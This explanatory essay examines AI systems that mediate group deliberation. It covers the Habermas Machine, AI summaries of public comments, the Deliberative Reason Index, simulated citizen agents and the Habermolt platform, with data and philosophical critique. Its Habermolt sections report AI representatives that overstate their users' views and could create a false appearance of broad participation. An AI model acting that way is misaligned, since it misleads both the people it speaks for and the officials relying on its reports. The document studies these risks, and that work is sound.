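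Tessler partly accepts this. At the talk The GovLab reported, José Luis Martí of Pompeu Fabra University asked whether the system leads people to agreement through argument or only refines existing common ground. Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with more traditional discussion. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines how the norms and values built into the machine relate to what deliberative democracy requires.

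Keeping people apart has advantages too. Participants may be more candid when nobody can judge them, and a confident speaker cannot dominate. But it also means we learn little from the experiment about how the system would work among people who must live with one another afterwards. Tessler and colleagues note that anonymous written exchange does little to build trust or empathy, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust one another.

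AI can also help a group without writing anything on its behalf. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to different kinds of preparation before a discussion. Some talked to a chatbot that helped them think through their own views without steering them towards any position. Their groups then scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the Discourse Quality Index, a measure of how well people argue and listen, than groups with no preparation, and 0.27 higher than groups whose members reflected alone. The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed.

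People who used the chatbot also reported more empathy for those who disagreed with them and a better understanding of their reasoning. Supporters of the Habermas Machine hope for such benefits, and here the participants supplied all the words of the discussion themselves. But part of the higher score may come from greater efforts to build consensus, so Revel's result does not show that the groups were equally willing to leave a disagreement unresolved.

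The choice of questions limits the 2024 findings as well. For the 2022 system, researchers generated 3,500 questions and removed those that seemed likely to provoke extremist views or discriminatory language, which left 2,922. The 2024 experiment also used filtered questions. Filtering was a reasonable way to protect participants, but it left the least evidence about the subjects on which people are most hostile to one another. The participants also had nothing at stake, because no law or budget depended on what they agreed. If they were deciding whether to build a real road, some might exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement towards their side. The system was designed on the assumption that people write sincerely.

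The experiment also doesn't show whether the shifts lasted. Participants gave their final positions at the end of the session, when the group's statement was still fresh in their minds. People who had found a new reason to support a policy might keep that view longer than people who had gone along with the group. Asking participants again a few weeks later would help distinguish the two, though even a lasting change could have begun as conformity.

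Some newer designs would make it harder to tell whether an AI found common ground or created it. *Habermolt* points out that AI mediation saves work for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. In the 2024 Habermas Machine experiment, people read the statement themselves, criticised it and reported their own positions before and after. A representative may change its position when the person it represents has not, so an agreement between representatives is only a prediction until those people have read it and voted.

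## What is lost when AI puts a group's views into words?

An AI-written summary or group statement can create a false consensus by omitting a view that some participants expressed, or by using wording so vague that people can endorse it while meaning different things by it. The Habermas Machine's statements gave minorities at least their proportional weight, but its groups had no more than five members. A public consultation may collect thousands of comments, and few people will check the summary against all of them.

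### How a rare view drops out

The simplest way to summarise a consultation is to give a language model the question, all the comments and an instruction in one long text. The model writes the summary a word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on the input and on what it has written so far. This procedure doesn't force the model to count the comments or check that the summary covers each one. If 200 villagers mention the hospital and one mentions a burial ground on the route of the road, the hospital has 200 times as many chances to influence the summary.

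A 250-word summary of 500 comments averages half a word per comment, so it has to leave out some of what people said. Much of this omission is harmless because people repeat one another. But someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether it left out just the repetition or also points that it doesn't mention at all.

For large groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table. It would then merge these statements ten at a time, and merge the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which is an advantage over a single huge summary.

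Merging can also erase the views of a minority whose members are scattered. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 residents object to the road because of the burial ground. If they sit at 50 different tables of ten, and the table statements leave out objections raised by only one person, nothing about the burial ground reaches the second stage. If the same 50 people had filled five tables, five statements would probably have mentioned it.

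### Measuring the gap

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on summarising public opinion. Three hundred Americans answered each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping. The models summarised 10 to 300 opinions at a time.

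Another 4,500 people judged a sample of the summaries written by five of the models. Each person first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion. They also rated how informative and balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers trained a small model on these judgements to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. This automated judge produced the scores for all 18 models.

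To study minority opinions, the team collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The team counted those who said yes as the minority and everyone else, including the unsure, as the majority. Each model then summarised all 1,000 opinions on a question at once.

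| Who counted as the minority | How much lower their representation score was (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| People who said they were in the minority, on tariffs | Up to 0.08 |
| People who said they were in the minority, on AI | About 0.02 |

Every model represented the self-described minority less well on both questions. The tariff gap of 0.08 equals about 0.6 points on the raters' five-point scale, which is large enough to matter. The gap on the other question was slight, at 0.02, or less than 0.2 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the tariff gap was larger because fewer people described themselves as a minority on that question, which made their views easier to overlook.

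The true gap could be larger than these figures. People often misjudge how common their opinions are, so some probably described themselves as in the minority when their views were popular, or in the majority when their views were rare. These errors would tend to make the two groups look more alike.

The figures may also overstate omission. The automated judge's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's ratings of representation, and it may have learned that people with unusual opinions are harder to please. A lower score doesn't prove that a view was missing, because members of a small camp may feel poorly represented by one sentence in ten even if that share is proportionate. The models were told only to write "an overall summary", with no instruction to include minority views, so the test measured their default behaviour.

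Averaged over all four ratings, the models' scores differed modestly, from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini. A convener could get somewhat better summaries by avoiding the weakest models, but switching among the leading ones would not have closed the gap. Giving the models more opinions improved the summaries up to about 100 opinions, with little effect beyond that.

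### Newer models

Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap may have changed. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) still treats the overweighting of majority views as a problem. It proposes dividing the opinions into categories and giving the model a small sample that reflects every category. This made the summaries more balanced, although a view that only one person holds may never enter the sample. Another approach is to have the model work out how common each view is before it writes. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that this can help larger models but is less reliable in smaller ones.

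Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, tested newer models on a related task, sorting comments by their main argument. They used 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. All four models were good at telling support from opposition, and on average matched human labels for 93% to 96% of the comments checked. But they divided the same comments into very different numbers of themes:

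| Model | Average number of themes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 232 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 162 |
| Mistral Medium | 137 |

A model that uses more themes may give one argument two names, but one that uses fewer is more likely to lose a rare argument in a broad category such as "cost". An agency that checked only whether its model could tell supporters from opponents would miss this loss, because the model would still get an excellent score.

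The researchers also made the models choose from 17 categories that human experts had drawn up. The deepest disagreements between models then vanished, but Najera and colleagues argue that the list had suppressed them, since a comment that made several arguments still received one label. In a follow-up with 40 comments, a human reader saw all the models' labels and could revise their own. The revisions often described a comment in a way that no model had. Running several models can show where a summary is uncertain, but it may still take a person to notice some arguments.

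### Does it matter who comments first?

If models give more weight to the beginning of a long input, people who comment late will have less influence on the summary. The evidence for this is limited. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, and the model summarised each set in all six possible orders. The summaries were slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but no closer to the second than to the third. Order had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual consistency.

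Three articles are a poor substitute for hundreds of short comments. Zhu and colleagues list sensitivity to input order among the weaknesses of AI summaries of public opinion, but they give no figure for it. The risk is probably greatest when the comments are sorted by group. Ma cites a 2024 study by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets arranged by dialect could favour whichever group came first. A council that listed all the villagers' comments before the conservationists' might get a similar result. It could check by shuffling the comments and summarising them again.

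### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

Vague wording is harder to detect than omission because the participants did endorse the text. It is also easy to confuse with an honest kind of agreement. In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people agree on a decision without agreeing on the theory that justifies it. For example, two judges may reach the same verdict although one cares most about liberty and the other about equality.

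In the road dispute, villagers and conservationists might both support a weekly clinic in the village hall. The villagers want quicker treatment, and the conservationists hope that a clinic will weaken the case for the road. Patients benefit while the dispute continues. Sunstein valued such agreements because they let people with deep differences make decisions together without giving up their basic beliefs. The agreement is genuine as long as the council reports it as support for the clinic, not as a shared view of the forest.

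Sunstein also described the reverse pattern, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Two people may both believe in racial equality and take opposite sides on affirmative action. A vague group statement produces this second kind of agreement, which can also be useful. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* points out that ambiguity lets people who share broad goals put off a dispute about details, and lets a law adapt to circumstances its drafters did not foresee.

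The postponed dispute can be serious. The same paper cites Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, which failed by barely a percentage point. The wording of the question left doubt about what a "Yes" would have authorised. Canada later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge, before a vote, whether a referendum question is clear enough.

### Why large groups may get bland statements

Tessler and colleagues found the Habermas Machine's statements informative in small groups, but warn that seeking endorsement from a very large group may produce short, bland text. Suppose a statement contains one firm commitment, and each person independently has a 90% chance of accepting it. The chance that everyone accepts it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, in a group of five, but 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, in a group of 50. A system that aimed for unanimity in the larger group would nearly always have to drop the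 commitment. There is less need to drop it if the aim is majority support, as in the Habermas Machine's own elections, because a specific statement can then win despite some objections.

Statements written for small groups can be bland too. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compares statements produced by different AI methods on whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. One participant called for proportional representation. A version of the Habermas Machine that relied on prompting produced a statement that began by saying the idea of a golden age "is complex and contentious", which almost nobody would dispute. Another version produced a statement with a clear position, that democracy "is in danger worldwide". Both versions used the same participants' opinions, so the blandness came from the method.

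Designers can make statements less vague by asking the model for more detail. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) prompts its model to write a strong opinion with "a single, clear stance" and a very high level of detail, and to avoid listing multiple viewpoints. The system also imposes a minimum length. Avoiding multiple viewpoints is reasonable when the system writes a separate statement for each like-minded group, as this one does. If a convener used the same prompt to write one statement for a divided public, the result would be detailed but would leave out some people's views.

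### A fair wage

An evaluator has to measure support for a sentence separately from its clarity. The scoring guide in *Agora* (2026), a system for teaching people to find consensus, gives the example "the wage should be fair", which may win high support but deserves a low score for quality because it is ambiguous.

Suppose 100 people consider that sentence and a more specific one about the minimum wage. Everyone who endorses a sentence then answers the question "Would a minimum wage of £13 an hour satisfy this statement?"

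| | "The minimum wage should be fair" | "The minimum wage should be at least £15 an hour" |
|---|---|---|
| People who endorse it | 90 | 55 |
| Endorsers who say £13 would satisfy it | 45 | 0 |
| Endorsers who say £13 would not satisfy it | 45 | 55 |

A ranking by approval would put the first sentence top, with 90% support, but the follow-up question shows that its supporters are evenly split over whether £13 is enough. The second sentence has much less support, but its supporters agree on what it rules out. A government setting the wage would learn more from the second result, even though it shows a divided public.

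One follow-up question may not be enough. If everyone had agreed that £13 was fair, they might still have disagreed about £12. Asking people for the lowest wage they would call fair would reveal the whole range.

### Do vague statements bridge better?

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* automates this kind of follow-up question. Its researchers expected ambiguity to help statements win support from both sides, and used four Polis datasets to find out. One was Taiwan's consultation on Uber, and the others came from a 2022 Austrian consultation on climate policy, covering energy, housing, and production and consumption. The scoring relied on simulated readers, as in the paper's analysis of Habermas Machine statements:

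1. A language model reads pairs of statements from the consultation and invents concrete proposals that fit one statement but conflict with the other.
2. Each of 30 simulated people answers whether each proposal is compatible with the statement and, separately, whether the proposal contradicts it.
3. The software combines the answers into *p*, the average judgement that the proposal fits the statement. Disagreement about that proposal is 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*).
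4. The ambiguity score is the average disagreement over 40 or 60 proposals.

If all the simulated people agree, *p* is 0 or 1 and the disagreement score is 0. An even split scores 1, the maximum, and an 80–20 split scores 0.64. In the wage example, the answers about £13 would give the vague sentence a score of 1 and the specific sentence a score of 0.

The researchers measured bridging by max-min agreement, using the two opinion groups that Polis had found in each consultation. They excluded statements that too few people in either group had voted on, leaving between 63 and 133 statements per dataset. More ambiguous statements did not bridge better in any dataset. On energy policy they bridged slightly worse, with rank correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 over a range of voting thresholds. The researchers suggest that a vague statement may fail to reassure either side about what would happen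 in practice.

This is useful evidence against the idea that vague statements easily win cross-group support, but the measure has weaknesses. Nobody checked it against human readers' judgements of the Polis statements, which the researchers had machine-translated into English. The formula also treats a person as undecided if they think a proposal neither fits nor contradicts a statement. A precise statement about drivers' insurance could therefore score as ambiguous when the proposals concern taxi fares. This would blur the difference between vague and narrow statements, and might hide a real relationship between vagueness and bridging.

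The method does have an advantage over asking someone whether a sentence sounds vague. A rule that new commercial buildings must have net-zero emissions sounds precise, but a developer and an environmentalist may disagree about whether paying for a forest abroad counts. In one test, the researchers wrote ten policies that sounded vague but had clear consequences, and ten that sounded concrete but did not. When language models rated the wording directly, their ranking was nearly the reverse of the correct one.

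### What this means for AI-written text

The Polis result is about short statements that people wrote themselves. Even if vague statements are no more popular on average, an AI mediator that searches dozens of drafts for the highest predicted support might find vague ones that are unusually popular.

In the same researchers' analysis of Habermas Machine statements, vagueness mainly made supporters less enthusiastic. But the analysis covered only 612 statements that had each ranked first in their group, and without the losing drafts it cannot show whether vagueness helped a draft to win. The groups were also too small to test the warning about bland statements in large groups.

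Even if vague and specific statements are equally likely to win broad support, some of the winners will be vague. A convener usually publishes only a few statements, so it could ask the people who endorsed each one about two or three concrete cases before announcing that they agree.

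## How can shared reasoning be told from surface agreement?

Asking people about concrete cases can show whether they read a statement the same way, but not whether they have considered one another's reasons. Researchers who study deliberation have a survey measure for this, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). It checks whether people's level of agreement about what to do matches their level of agreement about the underlying considerations. They developed it for citizens' assemblies, and some now use it to test AI agents that stand in for citizens.

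### What ratings, manners and convergence leave out

Approval ratings show only that people find a text acceptable. As Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit*, participants could rank the Habermas Machine's statements the same way whether they had reasoned their way to common ground or the model had found a framing that nobody minded.

Discussion quality scores describe how people talk. Speakers score higher on the Discourse Quality Index, which Revel used to evaluate chatbot preparation, when they give reasons, show respect and engage with opposing views. A program called AQuA automates this kind of scoring. In the road dispute, a villager could thank the conservationists for pointing out the risk of erosion, reply politely, and still give erosion no weight when choosing between the options.

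People in a group may converge because they were persuaded or because they conformed, and either could explain the convergence in the Habermas Machine experiment. A group may also end in agreement because its members hardly differed to begin with.

### How the index works

Niemeyer and Veri (2022), in *Deliberative Reason Index*, describe the method, which researchers usually apply before and after a deliberation:

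1. Participants rate statements about the issue, called considerations, from "most disagree" to "most agree". There are typically 20 to 40, taken from public debate.
2. They rank a smaller set of policy options.
3. For each pair of participants, software calculates how similar their ratings of the considerations are and, separately, how similar their rankings of the options are. It uses Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two people put the items in the same order, −1 when their orders are opposite, and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.
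4. The software compares the two correlations for each pair and combines the results for the whole group.

Flechtner gives this formula, where *c* is a pair's correlation on considerations and *p* is its correlation on options (preferences):

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs)

Applying it to single pairs shows what the index rewards:

| Pair | Correlation on options | Correlation on considerations | Score |
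|---|---|---|---|
| Want the same policy for unrelated reasons | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6 |
| Disagree consistently | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |

Two residents might both oppose a road, one to protect rare birds and the other to keep lorries away from her house. A villager and a conservationist might weigh access and habitat differently and therefore prefer different options. The first pair would score higher on an approval rating, but the second scores higher on the index.

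An agreement can be real even if it scores low. The two residents both oppose the road, but reporting that they share a view of the problem would be misleading.

### How low can a score go?

Flechtner gives the index's range as −1 to 1, but the formula allows lower scores. Two correlations can differ by as much as 2, so a single pair can score −3. A group of five can score −1.4 if all five rank the options identically but two members rate the considerations in exactly the opposite order from the other three. Six of the ten pairs then have a difference of 2, which makes the average difference 1.2.

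The limit of −1 comes from the original version of the index. Niemeyer and Veri plot each pair as a point on a graph, with *c* on one axis and *p* on the other, and measure its distance from the diagonal line where the two are equal. That distance is |*c* − *p*| / √2. Each participant's score depends on the average distance of the pairs that include them:

individual score = (λ − 2 × average distance) / λ

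λ is the largest average distance theoretically possible for the group, so a participant whose average distance equals λ scores −1. The group's DRI is the average of its members' scores. Niemeyer and Veri acknowledge that single points can lie further than λ from the diagonal. As groups grow, λ approaches √2/2 (about 0.71), and with that value their formula gives the same result as Flechtner's. The range of −1 to 1 therefore applies to averages in large groups, not to single pairs or groups of five. Most real groups score above 0.

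### What happened in citizens' assemblies

The clearest example is the citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a disputed rainforest road in Australia. Its 12 members rated statements about erosion, tourism and access to remote areas, then ranked five options, from a bitumen road to closing the track and restoring the forest. Before deliberating, they agreed on many considerations, including the need to protect the rainforest and reef, but not on what to do. The index was close to zero (−0.02 in one publication and −0.07 in another). *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests.

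After deliberation, the index was 0.49. The jurors had initially favoured upgrading the road, but a strong majority now favoured closing it. Few of their views on the considerations had changed, except those affected by misinformation. A small group still wanted more evidence before endorsing closure, and the others accepted this as reasonable. The survey shows that the new majority rested largely on concerns the jurors already shared, which a vote on closure alone could not have shown.

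Niemeyer and colleagues studied 19 forums, including this one, and found that the index rose in 16. The average gain was about 0.113. Two of the studies had comparison groups that answered the same surveys without deliberating, and Niemeyer and Veri report no significant change in those groups' scores. Gains were largest where organisers spent time on group building at the start, for example by having participants write their own principles for the discussion. Longer forums did not do better. On complex issues, participants who expected to influence policy directly seemed to gain less, perhaps because some argued strategically.

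Conformity can raise or lower the index score. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that it usually lowers the score, because people adopt the group's choice without adopting its reasons. If people conformed in both their choices and their reasons, the score would rise. The researchers doubt that such conformity explains their results, since participants answered the surveys privately and pairs that still disagreed also became more consistent.

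### What a high score can hide

The choice of survey statements strongly affects the score. Niemeyer and Veri warn that very general statements can produce a high score before anyone has deliberated, because people easily find a common basis for reasoning about them. Leaving out a pivotal consideration or including irrelevant ones can also make the score artificially low. Scores from forums that used different surveys are hard to compare directly.

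The score also depends on which participants stay. At one forum on climate change, the strongest sceptics left when they realised that their views would not prevail, and Niemeyer and colleagues report that deliberative reason improved after they left. An organiser who published only the final score could present the loss of dissenters as better reasoning. The analysis covered 387 of the 722 people who deliberated across the 19 forums, all of which were in Western countries.

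A group of five people who gave identical answers would score 1 without having had any disagreement to work through. This matters most for AI agents, because several agents may run on the same model.

### Can AI agents stand in for an assembly?

Some researchers propose using AI agents to simulate public deliberation or speak for absent people. Flechtner tested groups of five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, using 11 model configurations. These drew on five model families, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and two configurations mixed models from different families.

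Each agent answered the DRI survey twice. In a third of the 1,980 runs, the agents had no discussion between the surveys. In the rest, they spoke for two rounds, with either a basic instruction to deliberate or a detailed one to consider others' perspectives and avoid premature consensus. The human figures for discussion quality come from a European deliberative poll, and the other human figures come from surveys of 407 people in the 12 assemblies.

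| Measure | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Diversity of survey answers beforehand | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Change in DRI | +0.099 | +0.029 |

The agents' discussions were about as well mannered and well argued as the humans', but the agents began with only about a third of the human diversity. (The last three rows of the table use the detailed instruction.) Mixing model families raised their initial diversity to about 9.5, still roughly half the human level. In the transcripts, agents who seemed to disagree were usually developing separate parts of a shared position. Someone who read only the discussion might think the agents had settled a dispute, when they had disagreed little from the start.

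The gain in the index was small and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.076. It was largest, at about 0.24, for a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and negative for healthcare reform in Switzerland and begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner suggests that agents do better on practical questions than on ethically contested ones, but the results for individual topics are too uncertain to establish this. The agents talked for only two rounds, whereas human forums often last for days.

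Flechtner also cites a 2025 study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, who compared the survey answers of 54 language models with those of 526 people in 24 deliberations. The models averaged 0.18 on the index and the people 0.34, although more than half of the models performed about as well as people on average. Newer models and those with extra reasoning did not consistently do better. Companies have since released stronger models than those in either study, and only a new test can show whether they do better.

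### Giving the agents different views

The agents might have been so similar because they all had the same instructions. To test this, Flechtner grouped real assembly members by their ratings of the considerations and had a language model describe each group's outlook. Each of the five agents then used one of these descriptions as its persona. This pilot covered 60 deliberations on three topics, with two models.

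The personas raised initial diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human average. One reason may be that every persona got one agent, however few people it described. On energy policy, the five groups contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so three of the five agents represented only 5 of the 29 participants.

More diversity did not improve the agents' reasoning by this measure, as the index changed by −0.058, which was not statistically significant. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the options. People discussing the same topics had converged on both, and more on the options. Flechtner takes this as a sign that the agents were adjusting their reasons to fit their preferences. But the agents had been instructed to hold their assigned viewpoint consistently, which may have made them less likely to change their rankings.

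### Replaying human discussions

A simulated group can also reach agreement more often than the people it represents. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this with the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Participants see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The correct choices are the vowels and the odd numbers, but most people get this wrong at first.

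Shao took 100 human groups from a public collection of online discussions and gave each participant's initial answer to an AI agent. The agents had to defend those answers but could change them. They did not see the correct solution or the original discussion. All used the same DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode.

How often the human groups had reached full consensus depended heavily on how Shao counted it:

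| Method of counting | Human groups in full consensus |
|---|---|
| Everyone's last recorded choice, including silent members | 24.0% |
| Only answers that people actually submitted | 52.0% |
| Only people who posted at least one message | 57.0% |
| Only the 45 groups in which everyone posted | 51.1% |

About a fifth of the people never posted. The software kept their last recorded choice, so one silent member could prevent a consensus, even if they had since changed their mind without recording it. The agents almost always posted, and each had to give a final answer.

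The agent groups reached full consensus in 86% of cases in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Comparing these figures with the human rate of 24% would greatly exaggerate the difference. In the 45 groups where everyone had posted, the rates were 51.1% for humans, 85.2% for chat and 95.6% for reasoning. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a comparison based on submitted answers gave almost the same gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points.

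The agents' agreement was not evidence that they were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the reasoning groups still reached consensus, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer, compared with 12% on the original puzzle.

Shao also prevented the agents from seeing one another's messages. Consensus in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on seeing what other agents wrote. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, because most agents found the right answer separately. Agents can therefore agree without influencing one another, because they share a model that solves the problem in the same way.

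AI agents can sometimes agree less than the people they simulate. In a much smaller test, Shao used AI agents to simulate a classroom discussion among 20 people about the ethics of using AI in hiring. In the real discussion, people with and without job-hunting experience moved much closer together, but in two of the three versions of the simulation the gap closed by only about a third as much. This result is closer to Flechtner's pilot, in which agents with assigned personas did not converge on policy options. A council could not correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed amount of agreement, because the simulation might overstate or understate it.

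### Habermolt's AI representatives

Habermolt is a public website on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of particular people. *Habermolt* describes how it works:

1. An agent interviews its user and keeps written notes on the user's views.
2. On a regular schedule, the agent looks for open deliberations that it thinks its notes cover. It joins them and writes a short opinion without consulting the user. Users can also choose a topic and give their agent an interview about it first.
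3. Agents read one another's opinions and may propose group statements.
4. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, picks the winner.
5. Users can correct their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time. A weekly email points out one action that may have misrepresented them.

When someone proposes a new statement, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next update them. The winning statement may therefore depend partly on preferences that no user or agent has expressed.

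Flechtner's finding about low diversity applies fairly directly here. Opinions that agents wrote without a topic interview had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means the same meaning, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Each agent wrote its opinion from its own notes, so the agents had not copied one another. The users may have held similar views, but the repeated phrasing suggests that the model's writing patterns also contributed. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

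The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who do not. Its result is still consistent with Flechtner's pilot, in which detailed views on the topic made agents more diverse. Habermolt's general notes may contain little about a new topic, leaving the model to guess the rest.

Habermolt's agents rank statements instead of trying to reach identical answers, and most questions have no correct answer, so Shao's consensus rates do not apply there. Shao's finding that agents can agree without influencing one another is more relevant. If 50 representatives share a model, their support for a statement may partly reflect that model's preferences, and counting it as 50 separate endorsements would overstate how widely people support the statement.

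The winning statements were also rather vague. *Habermolt* compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations, using two AI judges and no user ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a fully drafted policy, the judges gave the platform's winners averages of 1.5 and 2.2 for being specific enough to act on. They also rated these winners the most representative of the agents' views. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 2.9 and 3.9, but the judges disagreed about whether they represented the agents. One judge preferred them to an ordinary AI summary in 26% of comparisons and the other in 87%, so it is unclear how much less representative a more specific statement would be.

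Habermolt relies on users to catch misrepresentation, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. In the few detailed corrections, some users softened claims their agent had made too strongly, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". The platform's instructions to open with a clear claim and avoid words such as "however" may contribute to this overstatement. A correction to an agent's notes affects its future opinions, but not those it has already submitted elsewhere.

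*Habermolt* warns that agents could distort a result while creating "the appearance of broad participation". The Deliberative Reason Index could help detect this if researchers gave users and their agents the same survey. If the agents scored much higher than their users, or agreed with one another much more than their users did, the shared reasoning would come from the software rather than the people it represents. The researchers would also need to compare each agent's answers with its user's, because a group of agents could match their users' overall score while misrepresenting every one of them.

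## Should these systems aim at agreement at all?

Two people who disagree consistently can get the top score on the Deliberative Reason Index, whereas the Habermas Machine's designers counted a rise in agreement as a success. These measures reflect an older philosophical dispute about what public discussion is for. If conflict is a permanent part of politics, as some philosophers believe, a bridging system could produce a statement that every participant sincerely endorses and still mislead the public.

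### Arguing as if agreement were possible

DeepMind's researchers named their machine after Jürgen Habermas because, in their reading, he proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, Habermas (2022) writes that people often misunderstand the idea that political discussion is oriented to agreement.

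Aiming at agreement here means that each speaker tries to convince the others with reasons and accepts that they might convince him instead. Threats and bribes do not count, even if they get everyone to sign. In the dispute over the council's forest road, a conservationist who shows the villagers evidence of erosion is aiming at agreement in this sense, but a landowner who offers them money to stop objecting is not.

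Habermas expects this kind of argument to make disputes fiercer, because people who believe they are right fight harder to show it. "To argue is to contradict," he writes, and people cannot learn from criticism unless everyone is free to say no. He calls consensus in public debate "in any case unattainable" and judges a debate by the quality of the contributions. Citizens' arguments produce several competing public opinions, and parliaments, governments and courts then make the binding decisions. An outvoted minority has a reason to accept the result, at least for now, if everyone shares the constitutional principles that govern debate and voting.

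The DeepMind researchers' reading has some basis in Habermas's earlier work. Dryzek and Niemeyer quote his 1996 principle that laws are legitimate only if they can "meet with the assent of all citizens" in a properly constituted process. But this principle is a test of a law's legitimacy, not a prediction that a particular group will agree in a single session.

### Conflict that discussion cannot end

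Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, proposes agonistic pluralism, named after the Greek *agon* (contest), as a rival to deliberative democracy. She reads Habermas as blaming practical obstacles, such as people's attachment to their own interests, when discussion falls short of the ideal. She argues that conflict would remain even under perfect conditions, because people hold values that cannot all be satisfied at once and every political "us" needs a "them".

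Mouffe thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries. People try to destroy an enemy, but they accept an adversary's right to defend ideas they oppose. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. They may compromise, but she describes compromises as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation".

Mouffe also argues that every consensus excludes someone and reflects who had the power to settle the matter. If the council announces that the village has reasoned its way to building the road, the householders on the route look unreasonable, when they actually lost. Mouffe would want the council to admit that it chose between them and the other villagers, and to take responsibility for that choice.

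Mouffe's argument has two weaknesses as a guide to judging a bridging system. First, if every consensus excludes someone, finding an exclusion does not show that one result is worse than another, so an evaluator still has to ask who lost and how. Second, she predicts that too much emphasis on consensus will make people apathetic or drive them towards conflicts that democracy cannot manage. This is plausible, but her essay offers little evidence for it.

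Mouffe and Habermas agree more than their reputations suggest. Both expect the losing side to keep arguing, and both think a democracy needs some shared principles. They differ most on what argument can achieve. Habermas thinks criticism can bring people closer to correct answers, while Mouffe thinks accepting an adversary's view is more like a conversion than the result of rational persuasion.

### The price of sounding reasonable

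Other critics worry about who can take part on equal terms. Sanders (1997) argued that supporters of deliberation cannot guarantee an equal opportunity to everyone who wants to participate. Young notes in *Social Difference as a Political Resource* that when a discussion asks people to put the common good first, workers who want higher pay often appear to be pressing a "special interest", while dominant groups' interests pass for everyone's. Dryzek and Niemeyer report a related argument from her earlier work, that asking disadvantaged people to set aside their own concerns devalues the personal stories through which they often express them.

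A search for common ground can erase a person's objection without any ill will. Suppose a householder writes that her mother died in the house and that the council has no right to take it. A mediator might propose "Residents who lose their homes should receive fair compensation". The householder might even endorse this, since she would rather have compensation than nothing. But the statement omits her objection to the council taking the house and treats the loss of her home as settled.

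Young's practical reason for keeping such claims in the discussion is that people in different social positions know different things about how a policy works, and hearing from them can correct a one-sided definition of the problem. She also warns against assuming that a social group has a single view. Women or Muslims, for example, disagree among themselves and belong to many other groups. A system that wrote one statement for each social group could therefore hide dissent within every group.

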